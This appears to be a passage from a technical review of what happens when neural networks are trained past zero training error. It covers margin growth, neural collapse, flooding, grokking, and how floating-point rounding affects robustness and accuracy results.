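A solvable model does separate the two. Pellegrini and Biroli (2020), in *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units and unlimited training data. The label is the sign of $w^* \cdot x$ for a fixed unit vector $w^*$. As $h$ grows, the average output over seeds and the variance for an input on the true boundary approach

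$$\bar f(x) = \frac{\sinh(2\gamma)}{2\sqrt d}\; w^* \cdot x, \qquad \operatorname{Var} f(x) = \frac{\cosh(2\gamma)\,\|x\|^2}{2dh},$$

where $\gamma$ increases with training time $t$. Dividing the standard deviation by the slope of $\bar f$ gives the typical displacement of the boundary. Late in training it is proportional to $e^{-\gamma}/\sqrt h$. For Gaussian inputs, $\gamma$ eventually grows like $\tfrac14\log t$, so the displacement falls like

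$$t^{-1/4}\, h^{-1/2}.$$

Halving the differences between seeds thus takes either four times the width or 16 times the training time. With a finite training set, training time can only increase so far, because the run ends when every example reaches the required margin. The calculation also treats each unit as if it were part of the average network. This leaves out the corrections that training makes when a particular network gets examples wrong, so the differences between real seeds may shrink sooner.

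## Image classifiers trained long past zero training error

Training with cross-entropy has no natural end, unlike training with the hinge loss, so people can keep training an image classifier long after it has fitted its data. The theorem on growing margins in homogeneous networks gives a reason to expect some benefit from the extra training. In experiments, the gains in image accuracy have mostly been small, and several are more likely due to something other than the margin.

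### Four thousand epochs on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
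| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | $10^{-4}$ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9% while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. As in logistic regression, the loss rises because the outputs keep growing on images the network misclassifies. If those images account for nearly all of the validation loss, their average loss rose from about 8.5 to about 13.

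This is weak evidence that training past zero error helps. Training error was already zero at epoch 2,000, and from then on validation error fell only from 8.92% to 8.9%, a difference of two images out of 10,000. There was also only one run, and its validation error had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, so even the 0.2-point drop since epoch 400 could be noise. Soudry and colleagues tracked the norm of the last layer but not the normalised margin, so we cannot tell from this run whether the margin played any part.

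### Twenty times the margin on MNIST

Lyu and Li measured the margin of a four-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, with biases only in the first layer so that it was homogeneous. They normalised the margin by dividing it by the product of the layers' norms instead of by a power of the overall norm. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

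In a second run, they divided a base learning rate by the previous epoch's loss, so the steps grew as the loss fell. They raised the base rate by 15% after each epoch that lowered the loss. If an epoch did not lower the loss, they cut the base rate by about 7% and tried again. This run reached a margin of about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ in the same number of epochs. Its final loss was far too small for standard code to handle, so they computed each batch's loss relative to the previous epoch's loss.

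| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold, and test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Average test accuracy also changed only slightly over ten runs on MNIST and over three runs of a larger network on CIFAR-10. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes testing the maximum-margin idea in real networks by checking whether the margin keeps growing after zero error. These runs pass that test, but the larger margin did not improve test accuracy.

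Training past zero error may have made the network more robust. Lyu and Li used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that makes the network misclassify an image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the five checkpoints performed almost identically on test images for changes shorter than about 0.2. Against larger changes, robustness improved with each checkpoint up to the fourth. The fifth was always clearly better than the first, but not always better than the fourth.

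The margin is a plausible cause of the increase in robustness, because the margin divided by a suitable constant is a lower bound on robustness. However, margin and robustness grew at different rates, and Lyu and Li suggest that the constant itself changed during training. Even their first checkpoint had a loss about 300,000 times smaller than the final loss in the CIFAR-10 run, so the result is only weak evidence about training of ordinary length.

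### Robustness that came from rounding

In 2024 Humayun and colleagues reported that ordinary training, continued long enough, produces a sudden late rise in robustness. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the rise and then tried stronger attacks. They trained their main network, which had four layers of ReLU units, on 1,000 MNIST images with Adam. The original attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image step by step in the direction that raises the loss. They allowed changes of up to 0.06 per pixel.

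That attack fails when rounding makes the gradient uninformative, even if a small change would fool the network. When van den Beemt and colleagues rescaled the outputs before attacking, so that no two differed by more than 20, the measured robustness of the cross-entropy network dropped sharply. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic during training removed the late rise.

Networks trained on squared error showed a late rise for a different reason. Adam divides its steps by a running measure of gradient size, so the steps can become too large once that measure is tiny. The loss became unstable, and many hidden units stopped responding to any training image. The rise disappeared with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets this measure shrink.

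Under the same check, a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 for a million steps showed practically no robustness to the stronger attacks, while the small MNIST networks kept some. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even the stronger attacks missed some vulnerable images, or that the instability acted as a mild regulariser.

They did not repeat Lyu and Li's experiment, which does not obviously have the same faults. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the outputs rather than on the cross-entropy loss, and Lyu and Li used plain stochastic gradient descent with arithmetic designed for tiny losses. But the 64-bit run is closer to normal practice, and its million steps produced no late gain in robustness.

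### Neural collapse

Margins are not the only thing that changes after zero error. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at the features that reach a network's last layer, which acts on them as a linear classifier. They found that the features and the classifier approach a symmetric arrangement, which they call neural collapse:

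- The features of all training images in a class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network increasingly picks the class whose mean is nearest.

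They trained three architectures on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. Because some training labels are wrong, they counted 99.9% training accuracy as zero error (99.6% for ImageNet). The collapse continued well beyond that point. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), signs of collapse appear before zero error and strengthen gradually.

Test accuracy rose between reaching zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 points over all 21. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for a DenseNet on STL-10, a small image dataset. The largest loss was 2.7 points, for a DenseNet on ImageNet, where a ResNet also lost 1.0 point.

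These comparisons favour the last epoch, because Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the lowest test error at that epoch. They also divided the learning rate by ten twice during each run, which can improve accuracy by itself. Robustness improved too, mostly after training error reached zero, but the mean improvement was ten times the median, so a few combinations account for much of it.

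The maximum-margin theorem explains part of the arrangement. Suppose that the features have already collapsed to symmetric class means $\mu_c$, measured from the overall mean. Gradient descent on the last layer then converges in direction to the weights that minimise $\sum_c \|w_c\|^2$ subject to

$$(w_c - w_k) \cdot \mu_c \ge 1 \quad \text{for all } k \ne c.$$

The best weights sum to zero, since subtracting their average affects no constraint and can only shorten them. Adding up all the constraints and dividing by $C$ therefore gives

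$$\sum_c w_c \cdot \mu_c \ge C - 1.$$

The smallest-norm weights that satisfy this constraint are proportional to the class means, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. They also satisfy each separate constraint, by symmetry. The last layer must therefore align with the class means, which Papyan and colleagues proved by a longer argument.

That argument assumes that the features collapse. If the earlier layers could place every feature vector freely, with a fixed total squared length and equal class sizes, a similar argument would show that the features must collapse too. Several theoretical papers prove collapse in models with free features. But real features can't be placed freely, because all images share the weights that produce them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also points out that almost all of these results concern the training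 set. The margin therefore explains the form of the last layer, but nothing here links it to the gain in test accuracy.

### Keeping the loss above zero

Ishida and colleagues asked whether pushing the loss towards zero is useful at all. Their method, flooding, replaces the training loss $L$ by

$$|L - b| + b$$

for some small $b > 0$, the flood level, so that the gradient reverses below $b$. They applied this to each batch and chose $b$ by validation accuracy.

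They first trained a network with five hidden layers on small artificial datasets, flipping some of the labels at random. The table gives average test accuracy over ten trials, at the last of 500 epochs and at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Last epoch, plain | Last epoch, flooding | Best epoch, plain | Best epoch, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 10% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
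| Spiral | 1% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Spiral | 10% | 82.4% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Sinusoid | 10% | 78.5% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

Much of the gain at the last epoch comes from avoiding the damage that long training does when labels are noisy. Early stopping recovers part of that gain. The chosen flood levels fit this explanation. With 1%, 5% and 10% of labels flipped, no classifier can have an expected logistic loss below 0.056, 0.20 and 0.33, respectively. The average levels chosen on the spiral data at these noise rates were 0.03, 0.12 and 0.24. In noisy logistic regression, too, a good stopping point has a training loss close to that of the true weights.

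Flooding produced smaller gains on standard image datasets without added noise. At the last epoch, it raised accuracy from 98.45% to 98.76% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed the accuracy of a plain ResNet (from 75.38% to 75.31%) but improved that of a ResNet trained with data augmentation and a decaying learning rate (from 88.05% to 89.61%). Ishida and colleagues report one figure per setting for these datasets, so the smaller differences are hard to distinguish from variation between seeds.

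At the chosen flood level the networks often still had zero training error, so the harm did not necessarily come from fitting every label. A growing margin cannot easily explain the benefit of flooding, because flooding stops the outputs from growing. For instance, if every example has a logistic loss of 0.05, every margin stays at about 3. The weights can still change direction while the loss stays level, which could raise the normalised margin, but Ishida and colleagues did not measure the normalised margin. They suggest instead that the weights drift into regions where the loss is flatter, and their plots show the test loss becoming flatter during flooding.

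### Grokking

The largest late gains come from small arithmetic tasks rather than image datasets. Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached 100%. In one run in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, a two-layer ReLU network was trained by gradient descent with slight weight decay to add modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs of numbers. It fitted the training pairs within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance. After roughly ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

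The explanation combines two implicit biases. With large initial weights, the network starts in the kernel regime and approaches the largest margin for its initial features. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then shrinks the weights by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$ while their direction barely changes. If they start at scale $\alpha$, they reach ordinary size at about

$$t = \frac{\log \alpha}{\lambda}.$$

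Around that time the features start to change, and the network moves to a KKT point of its own margin-maximization problem. For smooth homogeneous networks, this transition is provably short compared with the period before it.

The settings of the modular-addition run are consistent with this. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 82% of their initial size after a million steps and to 14% after ten million. Larger initial weights delayed the jump, and stronger weight decay made it happen earlier, until the decay was too strong for the network to fit the data.

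In this theory the margin explains the late gain, but only because the network moves from the solution of one margin problem to the solution of another. This change can also reduce test accuracy. On data that a large Euclidean margin separates well, a diagonal linear network first reached perfect test accuracy, then lost much of it when it moved to the solution that maximises its own margin. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* calls this "misgrokking".

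### When rounding stops the improvement

Without weight decay, the same modular-addition network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually. Other networks never reach it because rounding stops their improvement first, a problem Prieto and colleagues traced to growing outputs. Once their networks had fitted the data, the gradient pointed largely along the weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Such steps mostly enlarge the outputs, until the gradient on the correct class rounds to zero. Setting that gradient to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way.

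They then removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights. A small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without the usual delay. In a homogeneous network with small steps, this change keeps $\|w\|$ fixed, so the loss can fall only if the smoothed margin rises. The result fits the margin explanation but does not favor it over other explanations, since any change in predicted classes has to come from a change in the direction of $w$.

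StableMax, another of their remedies, replaces the exponential in cross-entropy with a function that grows only linearly. Networks trained with it grokked without weight decay. If the correct output is $r$ and the wrong ones are $-r$, the loss shrinks only like $1/r^2$. For linear classifiers, gradient descent on a loss with such a tail generally does not converge to the maximum-margin direction. Grokking therefore does not seem to depend on convergence to that direction.

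Barron and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but corrected the arithmetic used to compute it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correction raised the average test accuracy of a small transformer learning addition modulo 31 with weight decay from 94.3% to 100%. With the standard code, the loss had spiked repeatedly. Adam's measure of gradient size shrank while the gradients rounded to nearly zero. When a few examples fell back below the rounding threshold, their gradients returned and Adam took an oversized step. On a harder task without weight decay, one such spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version reached 85%.

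Their experiments also compare output size with accuracy. With weight decay, the margin stops growing near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is Adam's stability constant, because beyond that point Adam's steps are too small to outweigh the decay. Reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$ raised the final margin from 17.9 to 36.8, but test accuracy was 100% with the larger $\epsilon$ and 99% with the smaller, a difference within the spread between seeds. These margins are not normalised, so the comparison shows only that larger outputs did not improve accuracy.

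Barron and colleagues say that margins this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The final loss in the CIFAR-10 run, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, corresponds to a margin of about 10 if every image has the same loss. That margin is below the 32-bit threshold of 16.6 but above the bf16 threshold of 5.5, so the run would probably have stalled much earlier if its loss had been computed in bf16.

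### Training that sees each example about once

The question of what to do after zero training error does not arise when training uses each example about once, as much of the pretraining of large language models does, because there is no fixed training set to fit. Every batch is new, so its loss before the update estimates the loss on unseen data. If the labels or next words are partly unpredictable, the average loss cannot approach zero, and increasing the norm of the weights indefinitely would eventually raise it. Soudry and colleagues describe a single pass as the extreme case of early stopping. The question does arise when people fine-tune such a model with many passes over a small dataset.
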